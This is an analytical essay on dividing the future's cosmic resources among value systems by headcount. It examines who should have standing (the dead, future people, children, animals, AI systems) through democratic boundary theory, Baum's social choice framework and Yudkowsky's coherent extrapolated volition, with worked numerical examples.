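# Who is counted when the future is divided by headcount

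## How a headcount turns numbers of adherents into shares of the future

Division by headcount is a proposal for settling disagreement about how the resources of the long-term future should be used. A view on that question is called a value system. Each counted being counts once, towards the value system it holds, and each value system receives a share of the resources in proportion to its number of adherents. If a tenth of the counted beings hold a value system, a tenth of the resources go to the uses they favour.

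Most of these resources lie beyond Earth. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, puts humanity's power use in the 1970s at about 10 terawatts and the sun's output at 400 trillion terawatts, forty trillion times as much. By his figures, the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, and the Virgo Supercluster, the much larger group of galaxies around it, has about 200 trillion. A civilisation that could use even a tiny fraction of these resources would have far more than it needed to feed, house and cure everyone alive today.

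*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that abundance on that scale would end most quarrels over its use. People with very different outlooks agree today on the worth of health, wealth and autonomy, largely because these help with almost any further aim. Once everyone has plenty of them, people turn to what is worth having for its own sake, and there they disagree. A life arranged for the greatest pleasure might drift towards undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left in it, and someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences would see little value in that. Many rival outlooks already exist. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* lists utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists alongside Hindus, Buddhists, Christians, Muslims and Jews.

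Some groups with different goals could divide the future with little loss to either. Forethought describes a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, both would come very close to the best future they can conceive of, because one galaxy is enough for the majority. But if two groups each value every additional galaxy as much as the one before and want to use it in incompatible ways, one group's gain is usually the other's loss, and the size of the shares matters a great deal.

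### Numbers of adherents and power

In his essay, Tomasik pictures each value system as an arrow pointing towards whatever the system favours. Adrian Hutter suggested that the arrow's length could represent the number of people who hold the view, and Tomasik added that it could instead represent a faction's power. Adding the arrows gives a candidate compromise. In Tomasik's example, an agent that wants only paperclips has twice the power of a rival that wants only staples. The sum is two parts paperclips to one part staples, so two-thirds of the resources go to paperclips. If the lengths represent numbers of adherents instead of power, the same calculation gives each view a share of the resources by headcount.

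That substitution turns a forecast into a recommendation. Tomasik thinks real bargains follow power, whatever our intuitions about an equal say, because no faction will accept less than it could expect from fighting on. A faction with a tenth of the adherents might have an even chance of winning a contest for control. If it values each unit of resources equally, it will turn down a tenth of them, because it expects half from the contest. A division by headcount therefore needs parties who accept it as fair, or an institution strong enough to impose it. There are also other ways to decide, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) treats the right mix of democracy, markets and AI advice for deciding how to use space resources as a very open question.

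Giving each individual an equal parcel would produce the same shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a society of a million people, each of whom owns a distant galaxy and decides what to do with it. If 100,000 of them held one view and devoted their galaxies to it, that view would get a tenth of the total. The two schemes diverge once owners can sell, because a headcount by itself fixes only the starting shares. The 2026 LessWrong post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which people receive claims on space resources and may then trade them freely. It compares these claims to the privatisation vouchers of post-Soviet Russia, which ordinary citizens largely sold cheaply, so that control passed to a few hands within a decade. The post proposes forbidding sales altogether.

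### Holding a view, having interests and having standing

A value holder is a being to whom a value system can be ascribed. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally. Most adults are both, so the two are easily confused. A newborn is a moral patient, since it can suffer and be wronged, but it has no view about how distant galaxies should be used. A philosopher who died two centuries ago is a value holder but not a moral patient. Her books may explain her view in more detail than most living people could explain theirs, but she has no experiences that anyone could now make better or worse.

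To be counted, a being needs standing, which neither property gives it. In law, standing is the right to bring a case or otherwise take part in one. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) uses the term for having one's ethical views included in a process of social choice, a procedure that derives a group decision from the views of individuals. Baum's running example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. If they like speed, the car may use more energy and pollute more. The people who breathe the pollution are moral patients, and they are also value holders because they have opinions about how cars should drive, but the car's designers have given them no standing.

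Ascription is the step of deciding which value system a counted being adds to. A being's own statement will often settle this, but even a competent adult can be hard to classify. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A questionnaire would record her preference for saving energy, while a log of her driving would record a preference for speed, so she could be counted under either value even though she has standing and views of her own. When a being cannot state a view, a proxy has to state one on its behalf, much as a trusted associate may cast an absent member's vote.

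Each share belongs to a value system rather than to the individuals counted as its adherents, so beings who are not counted can still benefit. If some of the counted people care about the welfare of all sentient creatures, their value system's share may go toward caring for hens, even though hens are not counted. A counted person whose ideals are entirely unselfish may get no personal benefit from the resources she helped to direct.

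### Baum's three decisions

Baum's paper is about AI systems that would act on society's aggregate ethical views, but he notes that every social choice process involves the same three decisions, and dividing resources does too. They are standing (who or what the process includes), measurement (how to find out each member's values) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Elections measure values by voting, markets by buying and selling, and researchers by surveys or by watching behaviour. Baum's central claim is that society has no single aggregate view to discover. Different decisions produce different aggregates, some of which he considers potentially catastrophic.

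Designers also cannot leave these choices to the process itself. A process can revise its own membership, but its initial members decide how. Baum describes this as the issue of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. A headcount has the same problem, because someone must decide whom to count before the count can begin.

This report is about standing, meaning who belongs in the count. It also covers measurement where it is difficult to tell which value system to ascribe to someone. The only rule for aggregation is that each counted head adds one equal unit to one value system, and resources are divided among the value systems in proportion to their totals.

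This rule avoids a classic puzzle of voting theory. Suppose three people rank three options in rotating order, so that each option is one person's first choice, another's second and another's third. In majority votes between pairs of options, each option then loses to one of the others. A headcount counts only first choices and gives each option a third, but it ignores how strongly people care. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a superintelligence do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought further. CEV does take strength of preference into account. Baum reports that Yudkowsky would allow a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity to counter a weak and muddled one among 60%. A headcount would give the two groups 10% and 60%.

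Baum also warns that a strict rule of one vote per individual can expose minorities to the tyranny of the majority. Proportional division weakens this objection, because a minority that makes up a tenth of the population gets a tenth of the resources, whereas an ordinary election might leave it with nothing. But the objection still applies to people whose deepest concern is that certain things should happen nowhere, because a share gives them no veto over what others do with the rest.

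### The example society

The effects of each choice about standing are easy to compare in an invented society of 6 billion adults, each of whom holds exactly one of three value systems.

| Value system | What its holders want | Adults (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The continuation of an inherited religious way of life | 3.0 | 50% |
| B | The welfare of all sentient beings | 0.6 | 10% |
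| C | Individual freedom | 2.4 | 40% |

If a thousand equally rich galaxies were divided this way, A would receive 500, B 100 and C 400. The count includes adults living on a single date, which raises its own difficulties. It is the baseline because it resembles the electorate of a modern democracy, but that resemblance is not a reason to think it is the right count.

Under a headcount, splitting a value system into smaller ones does not change its adherents' combined share. Suppose the holders of A belong to two denominations of 1.5 billion each, with different plans for their galaxies. Each denomination receives 25%, so together they still have 50%. If every value system instead received an equal portion, the split would raise A's share from a third to half, and every movement would have a reason to split in name only. The extreme case is people who each want resources only for themselves.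 Tomasik observes that each egoist has a different goal, so a million of them would count as a million value systems with one adherent each.

### What happens when a new class joins the count

Let *n* be the number of beings already in the count and *p* the share of some value system, so that *np* of them hold it. Now a new class of *m* beings joins, and a fraction *q* of the class holds the same value system, which adds *mq* holders. The new share is the number of holders divided by the number of heads:

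new share = (*np* + *mq*) / (*n* + *m*)

Subtracting the old share *p* gives the change:

change = *m* / (*n* + *m*) × (*q* − *p*)

The factor *m*/(*n* + *m*) is the new class's fraction of the enlarged count. The factor *q* − *p* is the newcomers' support for the value system minus the support it already had. A class therefore changes the share more when it is relatively larger or when its support differs more. Even an enormous class leaves the shares unchanged if its members divide among the value systems in the same proportions as the people already counted. The new share always lies between *p* and *q*, and it approaches *q* as the class grows. The changes across all value systems add up to zero because the shares always add up to one.

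In a hypothetical village of 60 adults, divided like the example society, 30 hold A, 6 hold B and 24 hold C. Twenty newcomers join the count, of whom 4 hold A, 10 hold B and 6 hold C.

| Value system | Share before (*p*) | Fraction of newcomers (*q*) | Holders after | Share after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 34 | 42.5% | −7.5 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 16 | 20% | +10 |
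| C | 40% | 30% | 30 | 37.5% | −2.5 |

The newcomers are 20 of the 80 people, or a quarter. B's share is 50% among the newcomers and 10% among the villagers, a difference of 40 points, and a quarter of 40 is the 10-point rise in the table. If the newcomers had divided 10, 2 and 8, in the same proportions as the villagers, no share would have changed.

A small group of newcomers can change a view's share more than a large group if its views differ more from those of the existing population. Four newcomers who all hold B would raise its share in the original village from 10% to 15.6%. Sixty newcomers of whom nine hold B would raise it only to 12.5%, even though they would double the population. A commenter under *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* feared that people might clone themselves to collect more allocations, which could increase both the size of the new group and its difference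 from the rest. If the clones share their original's views and each counts as a separate head, the class can be as large as its makers can afford, and *q* is 100% for the view they favour.

The effect of a class also depends on who joined before it. If the sixty newcomers enter first, the four who all hold B then raise its share from 12.5% to 15.3%, which is 2.8 points rather than the 5.6 they would have added had they joined alone. The final shares are the same in either order, because the same heads are added. But a statement such as "this class is worth five points to B" means little without the starting count.

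Under the formula, people who are already counted have a stake in who else is counted. In the village, admitting the twenty newcomers lowers the shares of A and C, and 54 of the 60 adults hold one or the other. If all 60 voted only to protect their own value system's share, they would refuse admission by nine to one. Voters do not always reason this way. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to enfranchise them. A refusal based on shares would show only that the newcomers disagree with the villagers, not whether they have a claim to be counted.

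## What could entitle a being to be counted

A being's claim to be counted must rest on some fact about the being that makes it wrong or unwise to leave it out, not on how including it would change the shares. Writers on democracy and on advanced AI have proposed five main grounds: the decision affects the being, the decision binds it, it can form a moral view, it has contributed to the project that opens up the resources, or it has the power to support or obstruct the settlement.

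### Affected by the decision

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius imagines a US referendum on where to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. Fallout from one site would reach only Americans, and fallout from the other would reach only Mexicans. The voters choose the site near Mexico. The vote was properly run, but something is wrong with it, and the obvious explanation is that the Mexicans had no say.

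The all-affected principle generalises this diagnosis. Fung and Gray state it as the claim that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) connects it to a maxim of Roman law and explains that it appeals because people without a say are likely to live under forces they can barely control. The division of the future's resources will affect whoever lives among them, so the principle implies that those beings should have a say, including future people, newborns and any animals or AI systems with interests at stake.

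The principle is vague about what it takes to be affected. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the effect must be actual, probable or merely possible. Actual effects cannot determine in advance who is counted. Whether anyone breeds hens in distant galaxies, for example, depends partly on the shares of A, B and C, and those shares depend on whether hens have standing. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, avoids this circle by including every interest that a decision might affect, which brings in nearly everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts his reading as the only coherent one but objects that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. The objection matters less here because a nearly universal constituency, which would make it impossible for a school board to choose a curriculum, might be reasonable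 for a division of the whole future.

Nosy preferences, as Arrhenius and others call them, are a harder case. Someone may be so disgusted by a neighbour's books or bedroom habits that her own well-being suffers, yet Arrhenius thinks she should have no power over them. Almost nobody alive today will ever visit another galaxy, so living people's stake there is mostly a view about how others should live. If such views give no claim, the adults of the example society have little standing over distant galaxies, and the future inhabitants have nearly all of it. If such views do give a claim, it is hard to see why the disgusted neighbour has none. A defender can answer that opinions about those galaxies intrude on no one because nobody lives there yet, but that answer fails once the settlement governs people who do live there.

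Beings can also be affected to different degrees. Arrhenius would give people more influence the more they have at stake, and *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* likewise raises doubts about whether rights based on interests should be equal. The all-affected principle can therefore determine which beings to include in a headcount, but it does not support counting them equally.

### Bound by the decision

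A rival principle, which political theorists call the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who must obey the result. It holds that nobody should live under rules they had no part in making. A division of the future would act as a rule, since it would stop the holders of each value system from taking galaxies assigned to another. Under this principle, everyone bound by the division should therefore be counted.

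Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast, is a difficult case for the view that only those subject to rules are entitled to be counted. Arrhenius notes that all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant. The Danes were not subject to the Swedish rules on running it, but they would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Hens are in a similar position, because the law decides how they live but places no duties on them.

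Some theorists prefer this principle because they expect it to keep the electorate close to its present size, but Arrhenius doubts that it would. Sweden's seat-belt law binds a man who never travels by car, because he would be liable to prosecution if he travelled in one without a belt. In the same sense, South African law binds everyone on Earth, since anyone could go there and break it. Ludvig Beckman has suggested a stricter test, under which a person must both have legal duties and face institutions that can enforce them. A test of coercion alone would count a caged hen, but Beckman's would not, because she has no duties.

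### Able to form a moral view

The argument from capacity is that only beings able to form a view on how to use resources should have standing, because a headcount adds up such views and a being that cannot form one has nothing to add. States use a rough version of this test when they set a voting age. The claim that a being without the capacity has nothing to add is weak, because a proxy could state a view for it. It is also unclear whether a being must have the capacity now, since a dead philosopher once had it and a newborn will probably acquire it.

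A person can have the capacity to hold views about how the world should be without being decent. Baum asks whether a social choice process should include serial killers and people like Hitler and bin Laden, many of whom plainly hold such views. Designers could exclude them, as some democracies disenfranchise convicted felons, but someone would have to define the excluded group. Baum cites Foucault's history of madness as a warning that such definitions change dramatically over time.

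Even a few such people may matter a great deal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on CEV, includes a 2023 note in which Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an objection to one way of bargaining over the future. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If a randomly chosen person becomes dictator when bargaining fails, that 1% can demand everything in return for doing no harm.

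Dividing by headcount would give them resources directly. Of a thousand equally rich galaxies, they would receive ten. If each of those ten has a value of −100 and each of the other 990 has a value of +1, the total is −10, which is worse than leaving every galaxy empty. The factor of a hundred is only an illustration, and the calculation could equally support limits on what anyone may do with a share. But it shows how much can depend on whether a very small group is counted.

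### Contribution and power

Contributors have a different kind of claim, based on the principle that the makers of a thing may decide what happens to it. On this view, whichever group builds the technology that makes distant resources usable should decide how to divide them. But nobody made the galaxies, and the contributors made at most the means of reaching them. The list of contributors also has no natural end, because the engineers relied on teachers, farmers, taxpayers, mathematicians who died long ago, and laboratory animals. It might include anywhere from a few thousand people to most of humanity, depending on where it stops.

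Contributions are also unequal and can be measured in more than one way. Arbital, in a passage that gives contributors a limited role, mentions what each person achieved, what each could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much each did as a fraction of what they could have done. A billionaire who gives 1% of her fortune ranks far above a nurse who gives a month's pay on the first measure, and far below the nurse on the last.

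The argument from power is that a settlement lasts only if those who could wreck it tolerate it, and people are more likely to tolerate a settlement that includes them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) accordingly lists among its aims that living humans should have no motive to fight over the design of a superintelligence. If power is the basis for being counted, a powerful AI system has a claim even if it feels nothing, and a hen has none. But power, like contribution, is unequal, so the argument favours unequal weights, and Tomasik's point that real bargains follow power applies here too. Counting beings for their power also rewards anyone who acquires the means to do damage.

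Living adults do well on most of these grounds. The table shows how the disputed classes fare.

| Ground | The dead | Future people | Young children | Nonhuman animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | Only if interests outlast death | Yes | Yes | Yes, if sentient | Only if they have interests |
| Bound | No | Yes, if the settlement lasts | By coercion more than by duty | By coercion only | If rules can be enforced on them |
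| Moral view | They had one | They will have one | Not yet | Probably not | Perhaps some |
| Contribution | Some | Not yet | Hardly any | Some, unwillingly | Some |
| Power | No | No | No | No | Perhaps some |

Whether future people count as "affected" is disputed. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now.

Grounds can also be combined. In *The Boundary Problem*, a collection of essays, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg explore patiency, agency and relationship as conditions for admitting AI to a political community. Requiring both interests and a present capacity for moral views would exclude newborns and hens, while accepting either would include them, along with any AI system that could reason about ethics but had no interests.

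### What the count is for

The best ground for counting a being depends on the reason for holding a headcount. Baum describes three reasons for basing decisions on society's views. The procedural reason is fairness, as in the American slogan "no taxation without representation", and it supports counting those whom the decision affects or binds. The wise-crowd reason is that many minds may reach better answers than one, which supports counting those who judge well. The abstention reason is that designers would rather not settle ethical questions themselves. Peace, which matters greatly to Yudkowsky, is a fourth reason, and it supports counting those who could fight.

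In ordinary cases, these purposes justify counting different beings. A hen has interests, so fairness may require including her. Peace and wisdom give no reason to include her, because she can't wage war and has no opinion about what should be done with galaxies.

The wise-crowd reason rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which Arrhenius (2004) discusses in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, three voters produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. Theorists who value democracy for its accuracy therefore have a reason to admit people by competence.

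A headcount, however, divides resources in proportion to support, whereas a majority vote would give everything to the winner. If each counted person has a 60% chance of holding the best value system, that system's expected share is about 60%, whether the count includes a hundred people or a billion. By the formula for a new class, newcomers raise this share only if they are right more often than the people already counted. If accuracy were the only goal, the count would include only a small group of the most reliable judges. A larger group provides insurance, because a single judge would give the best system everything or nothing, while many independent judges would almost certainly give it close to 60%. This insurance is valuable if the first few galaxies provide most of what matters under a value system, and much less valuable if each additional galaxy adds as much as the one before.

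Baum objects that the claim that a crowd reaches better answers requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd, and under the procedural reason designers are not supposed to choose such a standard. Designers who abstain still have to decide who has standing. Yudkowsky concedes this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Yudkowsky's case for all existing humans

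He himself chooses to extrapolate the wishes of every human now alive. Arbital defends this boundary at length, mainly against a proposal to include all mammals.

One argument for leaving mammals out of the starting group is that people might be wrong to think mammals matter greatly in their own right, and including them from the start could make the error permanent. Leaving them out looks safer because, if nearly all humans would want to include mammals after learning more and thinking further, their extrapolated wishes will bring it about. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay makes the same argument about chimpanzees, proposing to begin with the billions of living humans and let them decide whether to extend citizenship.

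Another argument is that caring about a being's welfare differs from wanting its wishes carried out. Animals' extrapolated preferences might include some we would regret counting. Arbital describes a scenario where the animals outvote humanity and choose a world where they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals.

People who care about animals can also use their own influence to protect them. An advocate might object that she should not have to spend her share on something justice already requires. Arbital replies that other people dispute what justice requires here, and that the programmers have no particular reason to side with her.

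Finally, Arbital calls living people a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiation because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. The boundary includes everyone in the current political process. Those outside it, such as minds elsewhere in the universe or the dead physicist Leo Szilard, cannot withdraw their support.

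Yudkowsky designed these arguments for CEV, and several are weaker when applied to a headcount. CEV could revise its own membership before acting on anyone's wishes, but a headcount may divide the galaxies only once. If hens are found to deserve standing after A has received 500 galaxies and C 400, they get nothing unless the owners agree to give some up, so exclusion can be as permanent as inclusion. Wrongful inclusion is still somewhat harder to correct, since owners can make gifts to beings left out, while recovering a share from beings wrongly admitted would probably take force.

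Animal advocates would also get less from spending their own share than from CEV. In CEV, strong preferences can outweigh weak ones, so according to Arbital, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty would probably prevail over a majority that gains little from it. In the example society, B's holders get 100 galaxies and no say over the other 900. They could offer A and C some of their galaxies in return for a ban on cruelty, but A and C could refuse. The worry about strange wishes applies best to both schemes, because beings with terrible aims could do harm with a share under either. Critics who want every sentient being included from the start reject the human boundary.

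### Why not count only the contributors?

Arbital admits that the arguments from mistakes and from strange wishes prove more than Yudkowsky wants, because the people who built the AI could also use them to exclude the rest of humanity. The builders might be wrong to think that including everyone is a good idea, and if it is a good idea, their own extrapolated wishes will bring it about. They might also care deeply about other people's welfare and still fear some horror in those people's wishes. Anyone who rejects these arguments for excluding the public cannot rely on them to exclude mammals.

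Arbital offers a safeguard against horrific outcomes. The AI first works out what everyone would want, then what the contributors would want. It uses the contributors' extrapolated wishes only to accept or reject the first result. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again with all living humans, but leaves out the parts of their decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. It checks the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes in the same way, and a second rejection shuts the system down.

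The same safeguard could protect a count that included mammals. Arbital itself raises that possibility and answers it with a political argument. Mammals neither sponsor the project nor allow it to proceed, and they do not get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world.

This reason for including the public separates them from mammals by their power rather than by what they deserve. It would no longer apply if a project grew strong enough to ignore the public. It also doesn't cover living people with no power, such as uncontacted tribes, for whom Arbital gives separate reasons.

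Yudkowsky's 2004 essay contains a stronger argument against counting only contributors. He imagines highly capable and morally cautious al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence, and asks what he would want them to do. Neither side could persuade the other to build in its values, so the best either could hope for is that the other would include everyone. The argument applies even to a project with nothing to fear from the public, provided its members are willing to follow the advice they would give to a rival.

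However, the test does not single out living humans as the group to count. A holder of B advising an unknown programmer might ask that all sentient beings be counted, and a holder of A might ask that her ancestors be included. Neither request names the adviser's own party. The thought experiment is good evidence against giving everything to whoever builds the machine, but it is compatible with several wider boundaries on who counts.

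### Five rival weightings

A comment on the Arbital page disputes that living people are an obvious place to stop. The commenter imagines five people with different proposals:

| Person | Who should receive weight |
|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person, equally |
| Bob | Every creature whose wishes anyone could plausibly extrapolate, equally |
| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their current influence |
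| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived, equally |
| Evelyn, who has many children | The people who would have existed in future generations |

The commenter calls these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and denies that any is a strong focal point. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter argues, the natural default would be to give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to break away. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator such an incentive by massively reducing the influence they already have. The commenter also doubts that abundance would remove the conflict, because many people care about more than their own lives. A reply points to newly added sections of the page, among them the defence of including everyone, so that defence is partly an answer to this challenge.

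Alice's proposal has the advantage of simplicity. Bob needs a test for which creatures have wishes worth extrapolating, Carol needs a measure of influence, and Evelyn needs a forecast. But people will not always accept a simple boundary. Dennis's proposal is nearly as simple, and the holders of A might prefer it if they believed that most of their ancestors shared their religion.

According to Arbital, people should find it easier to agree while nobody knows what the extrapolation will produce. Alice can then hardly persuade others to favour her wishes over Bob's, so equal treatment is the natural compromise. The results of a headcount are easier to predict. Anyone with a good survey could estimate the shares under each boundary on who counts, then argue for the boundary that favoured their side.

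### Who votes on who votes

The five could not settle their dispute by a vote unless they first agreed on who could vote. Suppose 60 people are in the count and 61 others apply to join. All 60 oppose admitting the applicants, and all 61 applicants favor it. If only the 60 vote, the applicants stay out. If all 121 vote, the applicants get in by 61 to 60, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A unionist might favour a referendum across the whole United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would regard that electorate's borders as arbitrary, and both could be sincere democrats. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 essay did much to open the debate, argued that the problem is logical. If those affected by a decision should make it, somebody must first decide who is affected. That decision should also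 belong to those it affects, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about its own boundaries.

Arrhenius's main reply is that Whelan confuses a standard with a procedure. Who is affected depends on what people's interests are and what the decision would do to them, and a vote cannot change either. He points out that utilitarians do not use the principle of utility to decide what well-being is. This reply logically breaks the regress, because a correct list may exist that nobody voted for, but it does not produce a list that everyone accepts. The holders of A may believe that their ancestors still have interests, and the holders of B may be sure that hens do, so someone must choose a theory of interests before the count begins.

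Arrhenius adds in a footnote that the regress has an obvious end, "when everybody is included". Goodin, in *Democratically Binding*, similarly argues that in an ideal world democracy could place no limits on who gets a vote. This is a good answer for disputes among people who can all vote. But Alice, Bob and Dennis could all endorse it and still disagree, because each means something different by "everybody". The dead and the unborn also can't take part in the vote that would end the regress. Someone would have to appoint proxies for them, and people would have to vote on that appointment too.

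Other theorists doubt that the problem deserves so much attention. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* calls it an analytical distraction from thinking about global reform. Rodin, in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, draws on Bernard Williams's political realism to answer Arash Abizadeh's version, in which a legitimate people is both the result and the precondition of a democratic decision. A working state can often leave the matter open because it inherits an electorate and can reform it gradually. But a headcount of value systems has no inherited list to start from, and shares can't be calculated without one.

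Baum's conclusion that designers must settle standing before the process starts therefore still holds despite these replies. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks a satisfactory starting group is enough if it can later improve the rules. He leaves open whether different starting points would lead to the same final arrangement. He also concedes that revising the rules can narrow the group as well as widen it, since a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

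Baum gives an example in which the starting group could determine the final one. Technologically enhanced "posthumans" do not yet exist, and most Americans in a 2016 survey opposed a range of enhancement technologies. If an AI consults only present-day humans, they may choose to stay as they are, and the posthumans who would have voted differently will never exist. If the AI also counts posthumans from the start, it weighs their presumed wish to exist against the human wish to remain human.

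## Children and people with cognitive impairments

A newborn, a man who has never been able to use language and a woman with advanced dementia all fall within Yudkowsky's boundary of living humans, yet none of them can say what distant galaxies should be used for. The argument for leaving them out is that a count of values needs values to count. It has four steps:

1. A headcount adds units to value systems, so each unit must go to some value system.
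2. Some living people have no settled view about how the future's resources should be used.
3. A person with no view has no value system to which her unit could go.
4. Counting her therefore adds nothing, or else it adds somebody else's view under her name.

Anyone who accepts headcounts has to accept the starting point, but the claim about settled views is less secure. Each adult in the example society holds exactly one value system only because the example stipulates it. Many real adults have never thought about distant galaxies and would answer a questionnaire about them with whatever they had heard last. Counting only people who already hold a view would exclude these adults along with newborns.
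Counting anyone who could form a view when asked would include these adults and most twelve-year-olds.

Judging people by the quality of their views would exclude even more adults. Justice Everywhere's *Are Persons with Intellectual Disabilities Unjustly Disenfranchised?* notes that this standard could disqualify citizens who hold anti-democratic views or believe the QAnon conspiracy theories. Their votes are more likely to damage democracy than the vote of someone with an intellectual disability, but nobody seriously proposes taking away their right to vote.

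The argument is stronger for people who hold no view and could not form one. They include infants and the adults whom Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, call radically limited because they lack self-consciousness and practical reason. A headcount could include these people without anyone inventing views for them. It could list them and leave their units blank, just as an electoral roll includes voters who hand in blank ballots. If the division then ignores the blank units, the shares are the same as if these people had never been listed.

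### Testing for capacity

Sorting people by ability requires a test, and testing billions of people would be expensive and produce errors. Suppose examiners in the example society wrongly fail 10% of A's adults, perhaps because the questions use secular terms, and 5% of everyone else. The count would then include 2.7 billion holders of A, 0.57 billion of B and 2.28 billion of C, and A's share would fall from 50% to 48.6%. People who knew this in advance would fight over the wording of the questions.

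States avoid most of the cost of testing each person's capacity by using rough substitutes, such as an age limit or a court order that declares an adult legally incapable. Munn, in *Capacity Testing as a Means for Increasing Political Inclusion*, objects that these substitutes exclude competent people, mainly the young and the cognitively impaired, and favours tests that would let more of them vote. López-Guerra (2014), in *Democracy and disenfranchisement*, also argues that a state with universal suffrage cannot justify a blanket exclusion of minors and the mentally impaired. He would still require capacity, but of each individual.

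Others reject capacity as a condition altogether. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Youth suffrage is disability justice* (2024) quotes a petition that compares voters to patients, who decide whether to go ahead with treatment even though their doctors know more about the illness. On this view, people should have a vote because politics affects their interests, whatever their expertise. Mraz reaches a similar result from the principle that people should have a say in rules that bind them. He reads the principle as giving a reason to enfranchise even people below a minimal level of competence, though other reasons could outweigh it.

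These arguments can give a person standing, but they don't determine where her unit should go. Unlike the patient in the analogy, who can say yes or no to the treatment, an infant can't make that kind of choice, and her interest in a good life does not single out A, B or C.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for including the powerless

Arbital asks why CEV should include very young children, uncontacted tribes that have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) who can be revived. None of them can support or oppose the project, so the argument from power for excluding mammals would seem to apply to them too.

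Four reasons support including children and people with cognitive impairments in CEV. Much of CEV's intuitive appeal is that its builders would not be behaving like jerks, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse in that respect than ignoring the powerless dead. Children and people with cognitive impairments will also be present in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if they were excluded. Including them also keeps the boundary simple, since "everyone alive" needs no further test.

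All four reasons have some force for young children. The prospect of living in the future is the strongest, though it would apply equally to people born the day after the count. The point about relatives carries little weight for an uncontacted tribe, because most of its members' relatives are also in the tribe. But the capacity argument does not justify excluding the tribe's adults, who have views of their own. Nobody can ask them for those views now, but a count could hold their units until somebody can.

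CEV can handle infants more easily than a headcount can, because it could in principle extrapolate an infant's wishes without consulting her parents. A headcount needs a separate rule for anyone who does not hold a view yet.

### Four rules for children's units

The example society has 6 billion adults and 2 billion children, so children make up a quarter of its population. Baum, in his paper from the late 2010s, gives about the same fraction for people under 15 in the real world. In the example, 1.4 billion children have parents who hold A, 0.1 billion have parents who hold B, and 0.5 billion have parents who hold C. There are 47 children for every hundred adults who hold A, 17 for every hundred who hold B, and 21 for every hundred who hold C.

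| Rule | A | B | C | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave children out | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Ascribe the parents' view | 55% | 8.75% | 36.25% | 0 |
| Forecast the adult view, if a fifth of A's children will move to C | 51.5% | 8.75% | 39.75% | 0 |
| Hold children's units until adulthood | 37.5% | 7.5% | 30% | 25% |

Under the formula for a new class, leaving children out has the same effect as counting them and assuming that they divide exactly as the adults do. In the example, that assumption is wrong if children mostly keep their parents' views. Baum thinks excluding children is arguably unfair in itself, and warns that it can also bias the result because young people are generally more accepting of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people.

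Baum adds that excluding children may matter less if their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. This is a reasonable argument about children's welfare but a weaker one about their values. A mother who holds A might give up almost anything for her daughter's health and still want every galaxy devoted to a religious life that the daughter will reject.

#### The parents' view

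Under the second rule, each child adds a unit to the value system of her parents. Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, applies a version of this idea to elections by giving parents extra votes for their children. In the example society, A has 3.0 billion adults and 1.4 billion children, for a total of 4.4 billion out of 8 billion, or 55%. B's total is 0.7 billion and C's is 2.9 billion.

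Deciding who counts as a child's parent requires many legal rules. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) separately discuss orphans, children in institutions or foster care, parents who are themselves ineligible to vote, noncustodial parents and emancipated minors. A headcount also needs a rule for parents who disagree. If a mother holds A and a father holds C, either one of them prevails or the child's unit is split in half.

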